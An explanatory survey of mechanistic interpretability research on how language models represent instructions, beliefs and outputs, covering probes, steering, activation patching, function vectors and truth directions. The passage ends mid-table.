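# Representations of what to do and of what is true in language models

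## Instructions, beliefs and outputs inside a language model, and how to tell them apart

A large language model takes in text and predicts what comes next. To make each prediction, it computes millions of intermediate numbers, which anyone with full access to the model can record. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, have found that many of these numbers vary with things people can name, such as the language of a passage, the truth of a statement, or the task that a prompt sets.

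Much of this work concerns three kinds of internal state. An *instruction representation* specifies an operation, a constraint or a goal, and changes the output accordingly. A *belief representation* tracks what the model takes to be true, and the model can use it to produce outputs. The term does not imply that the model has a mind. An *output representation* lets an observer predict the model's upcoming words or action. These are easy to confuse. For example, if a monitoring tool finds a representation of deleting a user's files inside an AI agent, the agent may have read about a deletion, may have been told to carry one out, or may be about to type the command.

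### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) briefly describe how they work in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. The model splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. At first, the vector for "cat" in "The cat sat on the" carries information only about that word. The vectors then pass through a stack of *layers*. In each layer, self-attention lets every position take in information from itself and earlier positions, so the vector for "sat" can encode that "cat" is its subject. A small neural network then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. The system picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

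Attention in each layer consists of several *attention heads* that work in parallel. Each head computes how much weight to give every earlier position and copies over a transformed version of what it finds there. The heads and the small network add their outputs to a position's vector instead of overwriting it, so each position has one running vector that passes through all the layers, called the *residual stream*. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) guesses that this vector has over 10,000 numbers per token in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. He had to guess because Anthropic keeps the figure secret.

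A model's *activations* are the numbers it computes at each layer and position. They last only as long as the computation. Training sets the model's weights, which then stay the same from prompt to prompt. A general fact, such as the capital of France, is stored in the weights, while the information that a particular user wants a lie about it is represented only in the activations.

A common working assumption is that a property corresponds to a *direction*, a fixed vector in the space of activations along which the property varies. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, treat forming such "features" as the lowest tier of machine understanding. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that "feature" sometimes means the direction inside the model and sometimes the thing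 outside it that the direction stands for, such as a curve or a bridge. They recommend the philosophers' terms *vehicle* for the internal state and *content* for what it stands for.

### Probes, steering and patching

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold. In the best-known demonstration, Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and 1.7% of the predictions were wrong. A classifier that chooses between two answers is usually scored by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative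 one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

A good score shows that the information is present in a form the probe can extract, but the model may not use it. The score also doesn't show which property the probe detects. Friedman and Duede (2026) observe in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that the Othello results look very different if the squares are labeled "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. A probe for truth might equally be a probe for what experts widely believe, because the two labels agree on most statements in a typical dataset.

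*Steering* means adding a direction to the activations during computation, or removing one, and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. When the Othello researchers altered the activations to represent a black square as white, the model's moves changed to suit a white piece there. Maar et al. (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, steered models at the end of one line of verse and changed both the rhyme that ended the next line and the words leading up to it. The effect appeared even in models that are small by current standards, from one billion parameters upwards. Steering shows that a direction can change behaviour, but a large intervention may produce activations that never occur in ordinary use, so the effect is then weak evidence about what the model normally does.

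*Activation patching* partly avoids that trouble by replacing part of one run's activations with activations the model produced in another run. Meng and colleagues prompted GPT-J with "The Eiffel Tower is in" and got "Paris". They ran it again with the activations for "Eiffel Tower" corrupted, so that the model no longer answered "Paris", and then restored the clean activations piece by piece to find which ones brought the answer back. A middle layer mattered most, apart from the last layer at the last token, where an effect was expected. By retraining that middle layer, they could make the model place the tower in Rome and give travel advice to match. But Chalmers notes that the retrained model still did not mention the Eiffel Tower when prompted with "Rome has a tower called", so the edit changed something narrower than a belief about where the tower stands.

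The information a patch transfers depends on how the two runs differ. If one run has a true statement and a "yes", and the other has a false statement and a "no", a successful patch may have transferred either the statement's truth value or the yes/no answer.

### Direction of fit

Philosophers have an older way to separate a belief from an order. Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975), takes it from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round a supermarket with a list that reads "beans, butter, bacon, and bread". A detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. At the exit the two lists are identical. If the man actually took pork chops instead of bacon, the detective can correct his list by replacing "bacon" with "pork chops". The shopper cannot fix his mistake by changing his list, because his mistake was taking the wrong item. Searle calls this difference *direction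 of fit*. Statements and descriptions are supposed to match the world, while commands, requests and promises are supposed to make the world match the words.

The content of a representation does not determine whether it is an instruction or a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which can be a prediction, a command or a threat. Chalmers applies the point to interpretability. If a tool finds the concepts *kill* and *humans* active in a model, the model could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even finding a complete proposition is not enough, since the system could hold it as a goal, a belief, or a supposition made for the sake of argument. He wants a log of attitudes as well as contents, with entries for goals and for judgments. To avoid a dispute over whether machines have minds, he works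 with "generalized" attitudes that could belong to a thermostat, which represents that the room is at 60 degrees and aims at 70.

Chalmers also distinguishes theories that base a state's content on *information*, meaning what causes the state, from theories that base it on *use*, meaning what the state causes. Probes measure information, while steering and patching test use. Information plays a clear role in beliefs, and a researcher who knows the facts can label examples for a probe. It plays a much smaller role in goals, which are defined mainly by use. Roughly, a system desires something when it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. Chalmers therefore doubts that probing extends to goals without some independent information about what the goals are. According to Williams and colleagues, how a model's mechanisms realise the difference between believing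 and intending is "under-investigated".

A model can represent that the user has asked for a lie. This representation is descriptive, because it is correct if the user did ask. A state that makes the model lie has the opposite direction of fit. A probe that separates "lie" prompts from "honest" prompts may be detecting either one. Here, only *operative instructions*, those steering the model's current behaviour, count as instruction representations. Instructions can also be implicit. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared users' prompts from two different years and found that the largest change, 14.9 percentage points, was in whether the prompt states the requested action at all, with users increasingly leaving the model to infer it.

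The line between instructions and outputs is also gradual. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, asks when a state that shapes behaviour counts as a representation rather than a mere trigger. A motor neuron whose firing contracts a muscle is a trigger, whereas a state of the premotor cortex that produces grasping, with whichever fingers and from whichever starting position the object requires, represents grasping. By her criterion, a state is a representation only if it can reach its outcome through different behaviours. An order to lie clearly meets this criterion, because obeying it means answering "no" to a true statement and "yes" to a false one. A state that just makes "yes" more likely does not. The rhyme states that Maar et al. steered are an intermediate case, because they fix a final sound but many different lines can lead up to it.

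### States that describe and direct at once

All this assumes that a state has one direction of fit or the other. Millikan (1995) argues in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that the simplest representations have both. When a hen finds food and calls her chicks, the call means both "there is food here" and "come". The chicks act on the call directly, without first forming a belief about food and combining it with a desire to eat to conclude that they should come. Millikan thinks the honey bee's dance works this way, and that human intentions probably do too, since they direct what a person does and also describe the person's future so that they can plan around it.

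She insists that such a state is more primitive than either a description or a directive, rather than a combination of the two. An animal can use a pure description only by combining it with a goal, which takes a capacity for practical inference that the chicks do not need.

Philosophers dispute how many representations are pushmi-pullyu, meaning that they both describe the world and direct action. In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga argues that the theory behind the category, which derives a state's content from its biological function, makes every representation pushmi-pullyu, and that this undercuts a main reason for having the category. For language models, the worry is practical. A model that has only ever had to affirm truths might contain a single state meaning something like "true, so say yes", and there would be no answer to whether that state is a belief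 or an output. Testing whether the model can separate the two requires a task in which the output it should give differs from what it believes.

### True and false statements, honest answers and lies

Show a model a short statement and ask whether it is true. Half the statements are true and half false. Half the prompts ask for an honest answer and half for a lie, in equal numbers for each kind of statement. Assume that the model has the facts right and does as the prompt asks. (Real experiments on lying are messier.)

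If a researcher collects only the honest half, every true statement gets a "yes" and every false one a "no". The labels for truth and output are then identical, so no probe can distinguish the two on those data.

Once all four cells are included in equal numbers, truth, instruction and output are pairwise uncorrelated, although any two of them determine the third. If T is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, I is +1 for "be honest" and −1 for "lie", and Y is +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", then Y = T × I. Each variable averages zero over the cells, and so does the product of any two. For example, T × Y equals T² × I, which is I. The output is the *exclusive-or* of "the statement is true" and "the instruction is to lie", meaning that the answer is "yes" when exactly one of them holds.

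A linear probe for the output that has access only to T and I computes a score aT + bI + c and predicts "yes" when the score is positive. The two "yes" cells have scores a + b + c and −a − b + c, which sum to 2c, so getting both right requires c to be positive. The two "no" cells have scores a − b + c and −a + b + c, which also sum to 2c, so getting both right requires that c not be positive. The probe therefore gets at most three of the four cells right. It can reach three by predicting "yes" only for true statements under an honest instruction, and its 75% accuracy might look respectable even though its AUROC is still exactly 0.5.

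Suppose a linear probe on the model's real activations gets all four cells right. Average the activations within each cell. Each average is the sum of a constant, a part that varies with T, a part that varies with I, and a part that varies with the product T × I. If the product part were zero, the probe would fail for the reason just given. So the model has computed the product and represents it along a separate direction, in addition to any representation of truth and instruction.

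The argument depends on the probe being linear. A degree-2 probe can multiply two features itself, so its success doesn't show whether the model had already combined them. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that a family of shallow probes that doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates must consist of polynomials up to some fixed degree, with linear probes as degree 1. On a task that depends on agreement between separate tokens, a degree-2 probe built on the product of two linear readings beat linear probes by 16.8 to 20.0 points of AUROC across several sizes of Pythia, a family of open models. That gain is useful for building a detector, but using such a probe makes it harder to tell what the model itself has computed.

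Even a successful linear probe needs to be interpreted with some caution. The direction it finds might represent the verdict or only the word "yes". Asking for answers in a reversed code in half the prompts, so that "no" means yes, would distinguish the two. Layers that mix features nonlinearly can also compute products of those features incidentally, and later layers may never use them.

### Three grades of evidence

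The weakest grade of evidence is that researchers can *decode* a property. In the four-cell design, they can quickly check what they have decoded by training a truth probe on honest prompts and testing it on lying ones. The probe will still work if it detects truth, but it will get nearly everything backwards if it detects the answer the model is about to give. If one probe works for truth and another works for the instruction, each with the other property balanced, together they show that the model encodes the two properties separately.

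A stronger claim is that the model *uses* the property, and showing this requires an intervention. *What's the plan?* makes the same distinction between representing and using in its definition of planning. "Forward planning" creates a representation of a later word at an earlier position, and "backward planning" uses that representation in generating the text that leads up to the word.

The strongest grade is *separate use*, and the standard evidence for it is a double dissociation: two interventions, each of which changes one of two things and leaves the other alone. Here the choice of intervention matters a good deal. Reversing what the model takes to be true flips all four answers. So does reversing the instruction. An experimenter who reports only that the answers flipped has not shown which state changed. Pushing every case towards one fixed value does better, because an ideal push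 leaves a different pattern for each state:

| Statement | Instruction | Normal answer | Pushed towards "true" | Pushed towards "be honest" | Pushed towards "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | be honest | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| true | lie | no | no | yes | yes |
| false | be honest | no | yes | no | yes |
| false | lie | yes | no | no | yes |

The push towards "true" stops the answers from depending on the statement but not on the instruction, while the push towards "be honest" does the reverse. Finding both patterns in one model would be a double dissociation between belief and instruction. If pushing along a direction produces "yes" in every row, it is an output direction, however the data used to find it were labelled.

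In practice, interventions shift probabilities and seldom give such clear-cut results, and often only half of the pattern appears. Suppose steering the model towards "be honest" leaves its use of the facts intact, but steering it towards "true" also disrupts its obedience. The two states may still be distinct, but the second intervention may have been too strong, or obedience may be easier to disrupt.

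## How a few attention heads carry a task

A language model given the text "big: small, hot: cold, clean:" will probably continue with "dirty". The text never mentions opposites, so the model has to infer the task from the examples, an ability that researchers call *in-context learning*. In-context learning is a good place to look for a state that specifies what to do, because the same query word can follow examples of many tasks. The right continuation of "clean:" would be "Clean" after examples of capitalization and "propre" after examples of translation into French.

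In 2023, two groups independently found that a model condenses such examples into a vector that also works in other prompts. Hendel, Geva and Globerson called theirs a *task vector*. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the whole residual stream at one middle layer, taken at the last token before the answer. Hendel's group replaced the corresponding activations with it in a prompt with no examples, and the model carried out the task on a new word. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) traced the task to something smaller, a handful of attention heads.

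### Building a function vector

Todd and colleagues began by averaging GPT-J's residual stream at the last token over many prompts with antonym examples. When they added this average at layer 12 to prompts that contained only a new word, the model gave the antonym 24.3% of the time. The average evidently carries the task, along with everything else the prompts have in common.

To isolate the task, they scored each attention head by its effect on the answer. For antonyms, the procedure goes like this:

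1. Run the model on many prompts that contain correct antonym pairs and end in a query word. Record what each head adds to the residual stream at the last token, and average this over the prompts. Because the query words differ, the average keeps little about any one of them.
2. Shuffle the outputs in the examples, so that "big" goes with "cold" and "hot" with "small". The model can no longer infer the task reliably, and "dirty" becomes less probable after "clean:".
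3. Run the shuffled prompt again, but replace the output of a single head with its average from step 1. Measure how far the probability of "dirty" recovers.

The score of head *h* on task *t*, which they call its causal indirect effect (CIE), is

CIE(h) = P(right answer | shuffled prompt, with h's output replaced by ā(h, t)) − P(right answer | shuffled prompt)

where ā(h, t) is the head's average output from step 1. They averaged the scores over prompts and tasks and kept the highest-scoring heads, which in GPT-J meant 10 heads out of 448. The *function vector* for a task is the sum of those heads' average outputs:

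v(t) = Σ ā(h, t), summed over the selected heads

The same heads are used for every task, and only their average outputs differ from task to task. They attend mainly to the answers in the examples, such as "small" and "cold".

Todd and colleagues then added the vector at the last token of new prompts, about a third of the way through the layers. They tested six tasks: antonyms, capitalization, countries' capitals, French translation, past tenses and plurals. The average accuracies were:

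| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples + vector | No examples | No examples + vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These figures cover only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten proper examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores. On 34 other tasks, with no examples, the vectors brought GPT-J to 46.1% accuracy and Llama 2 to 74.2%.

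The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. After "The word 'x' means", GPT-J produced an antonym of x 1.5% of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2% of the time with it. In a harder test, the sentence presented x as "a synonym for" the next word. The vector still raised the rate of antonyms from 2.4% to 52.7%, so at least in this small case, it overrode the cue in the text.

### Whether models rely on these heads

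In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested whether models depend on these heads in ordinary use by disabling heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared function-vector heads with *induction heads*, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. Induction heads had been the leading explanation of in-context learning.

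Yin and Steinhardt first found that removing either induction heads or function-vector heads hurt accuracy. The two sets share few members, and in seven of the models the top 2% of heads of each kind did not overlap. But a typical function-vector head still scores higher on induction than 90% or more of all heads, so removing many heads of one kind also removes some of the other. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but kept the top function-vector heads, models above one billion parameters lost about as much accuracy as when random heads were removed. Removing function-vector heads while keeping induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

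Part of the earlier case for induction heads came from a different measure, which is how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Induction heads do matter more for that measure.

In the Pythia models, induction heads appear around training step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads start out as induction heads, but Yin and Steinhardt never saw a function-vector head become an induction head. They conjecture that learning simple copying helps the model learn the more complex mechanism, though some function-vector heads never went through an induction phase.

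The causal score selects heads for raising the probability of the right answer, which could bias the result. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) select heads without this score. They estimate what each head would contribute if it followed its average behaviour for the tokens in the context, and look for the heads that depart most from the estimate. Those departures, taken from task prompts, work as function vectors and transfer about as well as those from causally selected heads, so the effect doesn't depend on using the causal score to choose heads.

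### The task or the answer words

A function vector might merely make a certain class of words more likely. To check this, Todd and colleagues put the vectors directly through the model's final step, which converts activations into word probabilities. The vector for countries' capitals gave "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid". On this evidence alone, the vector could represent only the kind of output, "some capital city".

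This explains much of the effect for capitals. Todd and colleagues built substitute vectors that matched the originals only on the 100 most probable words, and the substitute for capitals reached 58.1% accuracy, compared with 83.2% for the original. But for antonyms, accuracy fell from 48.2% to 4.8%. The antonym vector's top words were "lesser", "counterpart", "wrong", "negate" and "destroy", which suggest reversal but aren't the answers to most queries.

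Function vectors have strong effects when added in early and middle layers, but the effects drop off sharply in late ones. This also suggests that the vectors start a computation that needs later layers to finish, since a vector that simply made certain words more likely should keep working close to the output. Antonyms require such a computation because no fixed shift in word space can produce them. If adding v turned "hot" into "cold" and "cold" back into "hot", then 2v would have to be zero.

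Some vectors can be combined arithmetically to produce a vector for a new task, but this doesn't work reliably across tasks. Todd and colleagues took the vector for copying the last item of a list, added the vector for giving the capital of the first country, and subtracted the vector for copying the first item. The result should make the model give the capital of the last country. With it, GPT-J reached 60% accuracy, compared with 32% when it was given ten examples of the task. The same method reached only 6% for translating the last word into French.

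Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, focus more on the answer words. They distinguish *task recognition*, which identifies the possible answers, from *task learning*, which determines the answer for a given input. When a model classifies reviews, recognition limits it to "positive" and "negative", and learning picks one. They score each attention head on both, using the model's output vectors. The model has one of these vectors for every word in its vocabulary, and the vectors for the possible labels span a small subspace. A head's recognition score is the length of the part of its output that lies in this subspace. Its learning score measures how closely that part points towards the correct label and away from the others.

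Removing the top 3% of recognition heads cut the share of valid labels among the model's answers from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy collapsed. Removing the top learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30% but the share of valid labels by only about 10%. These results show at most half of a double dissociation, because a model that doesn't give valid labels cannot give correct ones. Yang and colleagues helped fill in the other half by changing the prompts. When they replaced the labels with arbitrary ones such as "0" and "1", removing the recognition heads had little effect, while removing the learning heads still hurt performance. When they scrambled the letters of the example texts so that the model could learn nothing from them, the pattern reversed.

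Yang and colleagues also turned each group of heads into a steering vector. In classification without examples, the recognition vector restored most of the lost accuracy, and the learning vector restored much less. The learning vector did better when the task was to write film reviews with a set sentiment, which has no fixed list of answers. They conclude that function vectors work mainly through recognition.

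This may well be right for classification, but it is harder to reconcile with Todd and colleagues' results on shuffled prompts. Those prompts already contain many words of the right type, yet adding the vector still raises GPT-J's accuracy from 39.1% to 90.8%. The vector must therefore supply some information about how inputs map to outputs.

### The same task in another format

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) compared function vectors for seven relations, including antonyms, synonyms and plurals, across three formats in four Llama and Qwen models. Vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal (they had almost no direction in common) when one came from open-ended prompts, which ask for a word, and the other from multiple-choice prompts, which ask for a choice between (a) and (b). If a function vector represented "give the opposite" in the abstract,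 it should be much the same in both formats, and whether the examples are in English or French.

They then searched for heads that do represent the relation independently of format. For each head, they computed how similar its outputs were for every pair of prompts, and checked whether the outputs were more similar when the two prompts shared a relation. The sum of the best heads' outputs is a *concept vector*. These heads lie in similar layers to the function-vector heads but are mostly different heads. In three of the four models, the top ten heads of each kind did not overlap, and in the fourth they had one head in common.

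To compare their effects, Opiełka and colleagues mixed antonym examples with French translations and asked for a continuation of "salty". Without steering, Llama 3.1 70B favoured the French "salé", giving its first token a probability of 49%, while "sweet" had 2%. They then added antonym vectors that they had extracted from each of the three formats. These are the tokens that gained most:

| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
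|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| French, open-ended | "su", as in "sucré", +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The function vector from multiple-choice prompts mostly made the model start a multiple-choice answer. The concept vector led to "sweet" every time, but only because the prompt already contained antonym examples. Concept vectors had almost no effect in prompts with no examples, and they did not restore the task in prompts with shuffled examples. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that function vectors can start a task, whereas concept vectors can only strengthen one that is already present.

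So "antonyms, answered in this format" describes the function vector more accurately than "an abstract task". This counts against treating the vector as the model's concept of an antonym, but it's less of a problem for treating it as an instruction, because instructions often specify the form of the answer. By Ward's criterion, the vector still reaches one outcome, an antonym in a particular format, through different behaviours, since it leads to "cold" after "hot" and "small" after "big".

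The concept vector looks more like a description of what the examples have in common. In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, an earlier study of two Llama models, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) found that the vector could encode the right relation even when the model gave the wrong answer. They found no stable concept vector for the relations "previous" and "next". It is still unclear how the two mechanisms connect. The concept heads may detect the task and pass it on to the function-vector heads, or they may be a largely separate backup circuit.

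### Task states that come and go

Li and colleagues tested where in a prompt the task state is. They gave Gemma 3 models lists of questions and answers, with "Q:" before each question and "A:" before each answer, and moved activations from different tokens into prompts without examples. Activations from the last colon, directly before the answer, restored performance on most of the 14 simple tasks. Activations from the other formatting tokens almost never did, although a linear probe could identify the task from nearly any of them.

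Most of the time, the model encodes which task it faces but has no state in place that would make it perform the task. Li and colleagues call the persistent signal "inert", which is slightly too strong. When they moved activations from the colon after "Q" to the colon before the answer, the task partly transferred, so a state can contain usable information even if it is ineffective at its original position.

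The transferable states are also narrow. When a prompt called for several tasks in a row, the vector from the colon generally supported only the first. States for the later tasks formed at the commas before their answers. On two tasks that required counting the colours or fruits in a short list, the vector recovered less than half of the model's normal accuracy, even with 32 examples. The model had learned to count from the examples, but no single vector at one layer carried that ability.

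### Written instructions

People usually tell a model what to do with instructions rather than examples, so the results for examples may not apply. Davidson and colleagues (2025) extracted vectors from written instructions and found that these vectors come from a partly different set of heads than the vectors from examples.

*Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) investigates at which layer a model starts carrying out an instruction. In one prompt, the model sees "fruit: mango, metal: iron" and has to name the fruit. The experimenters replace the internal state for "fruit" with the one for "metal" at different layers. If they do this at a layer after the model has read the instruction, it still answers "mango". The layer at which the replacement stops changing the answer therefore marks where the model goes from reading the instruction to carrying it out.

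Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, studied a model's internal state at the end of an instruction, before the query. They used OLMo 2, a family of open models available both before and after instruction training. In one pair of instructions, the first asks for an animal's typical colour and the second asks whether it can fly, so the correct answer for the same animal depends on the instruction. The researchers copied the residual stream at the instruction's final punctuation mark and pasted it over a filler token in front of a query with no instruction. The correct answer rose in the model's ranking, which shows that this single position holds a usable summary of the instruction. They call this summary an *instruction vector*. The result is compatible with that of Li and colleagues, because later tokens can retrieve the summary through attention.

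A linear probe could tell which instruction a summary came from with more than 98% accuracy, even across 200 rewordings of each. The effects of the summary were not linear, however. Pasting it in at two layers together, such as layers 3 and 7 of the smaller model, often helped more than the two separate effects added up:

effect(i and j together) ≥ effect(i) + effect(j)

Bigoulaeva and colleagues mostly scored the answer by one divided by its rank. This measure could produce such a result by itself, because a climb from 100th to 10th place adds 0.09 and a climb from 10th to first adds 0.9. But they saw the same pattern in the raw scores from which the model computes its probabilities. A plausible reason is that later tokens receive information from the instruction's position at several layers, so a patch at one layer leaves the information from other layers incomplete. An experimenter who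 tests one layer at a time may wrongly conclude that a layer hardly matters.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues also traced the strongest attention paths from the end of the instruction to the answer. Different instructions used mostly the same heads in the early layers, but the active heads in the later layers varied with the task. The researchers therefore describe instruction vectors as "circuit selectors" that determine the route later processing takes. They argue that models form these vectors before instruction training, which then enables the vectors to select circuits. The evidence for this is thinner because it comes only from tracing paths, without interventions, in one-billion-parameter models given short instructions.

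### Predicting whether a model will comply

Earlier work looked for a direction that shows whether the model will follow an instruction at all. In *Do LLMs "Know" Internally When They Follow Instructions?* (first released in 2024), Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2025) combined five types of instruction, such as avoiding certain keywords, with the same 100 writing tasks. They trained linear probes on four models to classify whether the response complied. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.88 on new tasks using only the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

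On new types of instruction, the AUROCs were 0.50 to 0.56, which is close to guessing. Training on 25 types instead of five didn't help. Steering along the direction raised compliance by only 2 to 6 percentage points, though random directions lowered it. Heo and colleagues found that the direction was more closely related to how a prompt was worded than to how hard the task or instruction was.

The direction is best understood as a prediction of whether the model will comply with an instruction. It doesn't represent the instruction itself, because its labels record whether the model succeeded, and the same instruction appears among both the successes and the failures. Later work on function and instruction vectors is consistent with the direction's failure to generalize. If models hold separate states for separate tasks and activate different heads for each, there is little reason to expect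 a single direction for "about to comply".

Later work also shows that a direction that detects a trait well can be bad for producing it. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) studied five traits, including refusal, truthfulness and wealth-seeking, in three models. For each attention head, they took the difference between its average output on answers that show the trait and its average output on answers that don't. Adding this difference often strengthens the trait, as expected, but in Qwen 2.5 14B, one such vector identified wealth-seeking answers with an AUROC of 0.97, and adding it made the model choose steadily fewer of them.

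Torop and colleagues found three of these inverted vectors for each combination of model and trait, but they were searching for them, so the count doesn't show how common such vectors are. When they added an inverted vector, later heads that normally detect the trait responded as if it were absent. They used this response to decide which vectors to reverse before the model generated any text, which improved a standard steering method in 27 of 30 experiments. A reversed effect in a test of a suspected goal direction therefore doesn't prove that the probe was wrong, and even an accurate probe doesn't show whether to add or subtract the direction.

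### How separate the "what to do" state is

For tasks set by examples, the evidence reaches the second grade. Models use these states, since adding a function vector starts the task and removing its heads disrupts it. The states are also partly separate from outputs. The antonym vector is the best evidence of this, because it leads to a different word for each query and works only when added early enough for later layers to compute that word. The vector for capitals is weaker evidence, because much of its effect comes from making the names of capitals more likely.

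It is harder to show that task representations are separate from belief. Adding the vector for capitals made GPT-J continue "When you think of Netherlands," with "you think of Amsterdam". That vector is an average over prompts about many countries, so it is very unlikely to contain the link between the Netherlands and Amsterdam. It supplies the operation, and the model gets the fact from elsewhere. Meng and colleagues did roughly the opposite in the same model. They edited the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, changing its location to Rome, and GPT-J still completed sentences about locations as before.

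The two results only suggest a double dissociation, because they come from different prompts and because Meng and colleagues edited weights, while Todd and colleagues added to activations. A proper test would make both changes in the same prompts and include tasks that call for false answers, since none of these one-word exercises called for them.

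## Whether a statement is represented as true

The vector for capitals made GPT-J answer "Amsterdam", but the fact about the Netherlands came from elsewhere in the model. Most research on how models represent facts addresses the narrower question of whether a model's activations mark a complete statement, such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada", as true or false after the model reads it.

### Finding a truth direction

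Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied this in Llama 2 models with simple statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. They used activation patching to find which activations might represent whether a statement is true. Their prompt gave two labelled examples, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They replaced the activations at one position and layer at a time with those from a run that had "Toronto" instead of "Chicago", and measured how much more likely "TRUE" became relative to "FALSE". Patching had an effect at the city's name, at the end of the statement, and at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. The end of the statement is the natural place to represent whether the whole statement is true, because attention can't use words that come later.

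They then looked for a direction at that position:

1. Run the model on many true and false statements about one topic, and record the activation at each full stop.
2. Average the activations for the true statements (μ⁺) and for the false ones (μ⁻).
3. Take the difference, θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻. Much of what the two groups share, such as the topic and the sentence structure, cancels out.
4. Subtract the overall average from the activation of a new statement and project the result onto θ. A positive score counts as "true".
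5. Test the direction on a topic that played no part in steps 1 to 3.

In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers classified Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy.

The probes might have detected probable text, since true sentences are usually more likely to occur. Negated sentences are a good check because the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to separate probable from improbable text. On datasets where probable sentences are often false, those probes did worse than chance at separating true from false sentences, so the truth probes must have used something other than probability.

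### Finding it without labels

People can't label the answers to questions they can't answer, which is a problem if the aim is to learn what a model knows about those questions. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) had already proposed a method that needs no labels, *contrast-consistent search*, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. It relies on the fact that a claim and its negation can't both be true.

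For each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", they wrote one text that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No". They subtracted the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and did the same for "No", so that the probe couldn't simply detect the answer word. The probe then gives the two texts probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimizes

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

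The first term enforces consistency by penalising probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second rewards confidence, since without it the probe could minimise the loss by assigning 0.5 to everything. With it, doing so gives a loss of 0.25, while p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2 give only 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The loss is always lower for 0.99 and 0.01 than for 0.6 and 0.4, however unsure the model is, so the probe's probabilities don't measure the model's confidence.

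Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the method was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted for bias towards one answer, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels was right 83.7% of the time. The method doesn't identify which of its two groups is true, so Burns and colleagues scored whichever assignment did better. This made 50% the lowest possible accuracy.

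The most suggestive result came from prompts that began with several wrongly answered questions. These prompts lowered the accuracy of the model UnifiedQA's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the model's activations still contained information about the right answer. But the wrong examples didn't mislead most of the other models, so this result comes from only one model.

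### Pushing a statement towards "true"

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether models use the directions they had found. They scaled each direction so that adding it would turn the average false statement into the average true one, as far as the probe could tell. They then gave the model a false Spanish translation, added the direction at the end of the statement, and checked whether the model labelled it "TRUE". If D is the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", the effect is

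effect = (D for false statements after steering − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

An effect of 0 means steering did nothing, and an effect of 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as true ones. In the reverse test, the direction was subtracted from true statements.

| Training data and method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
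|---|---|---|---|---|
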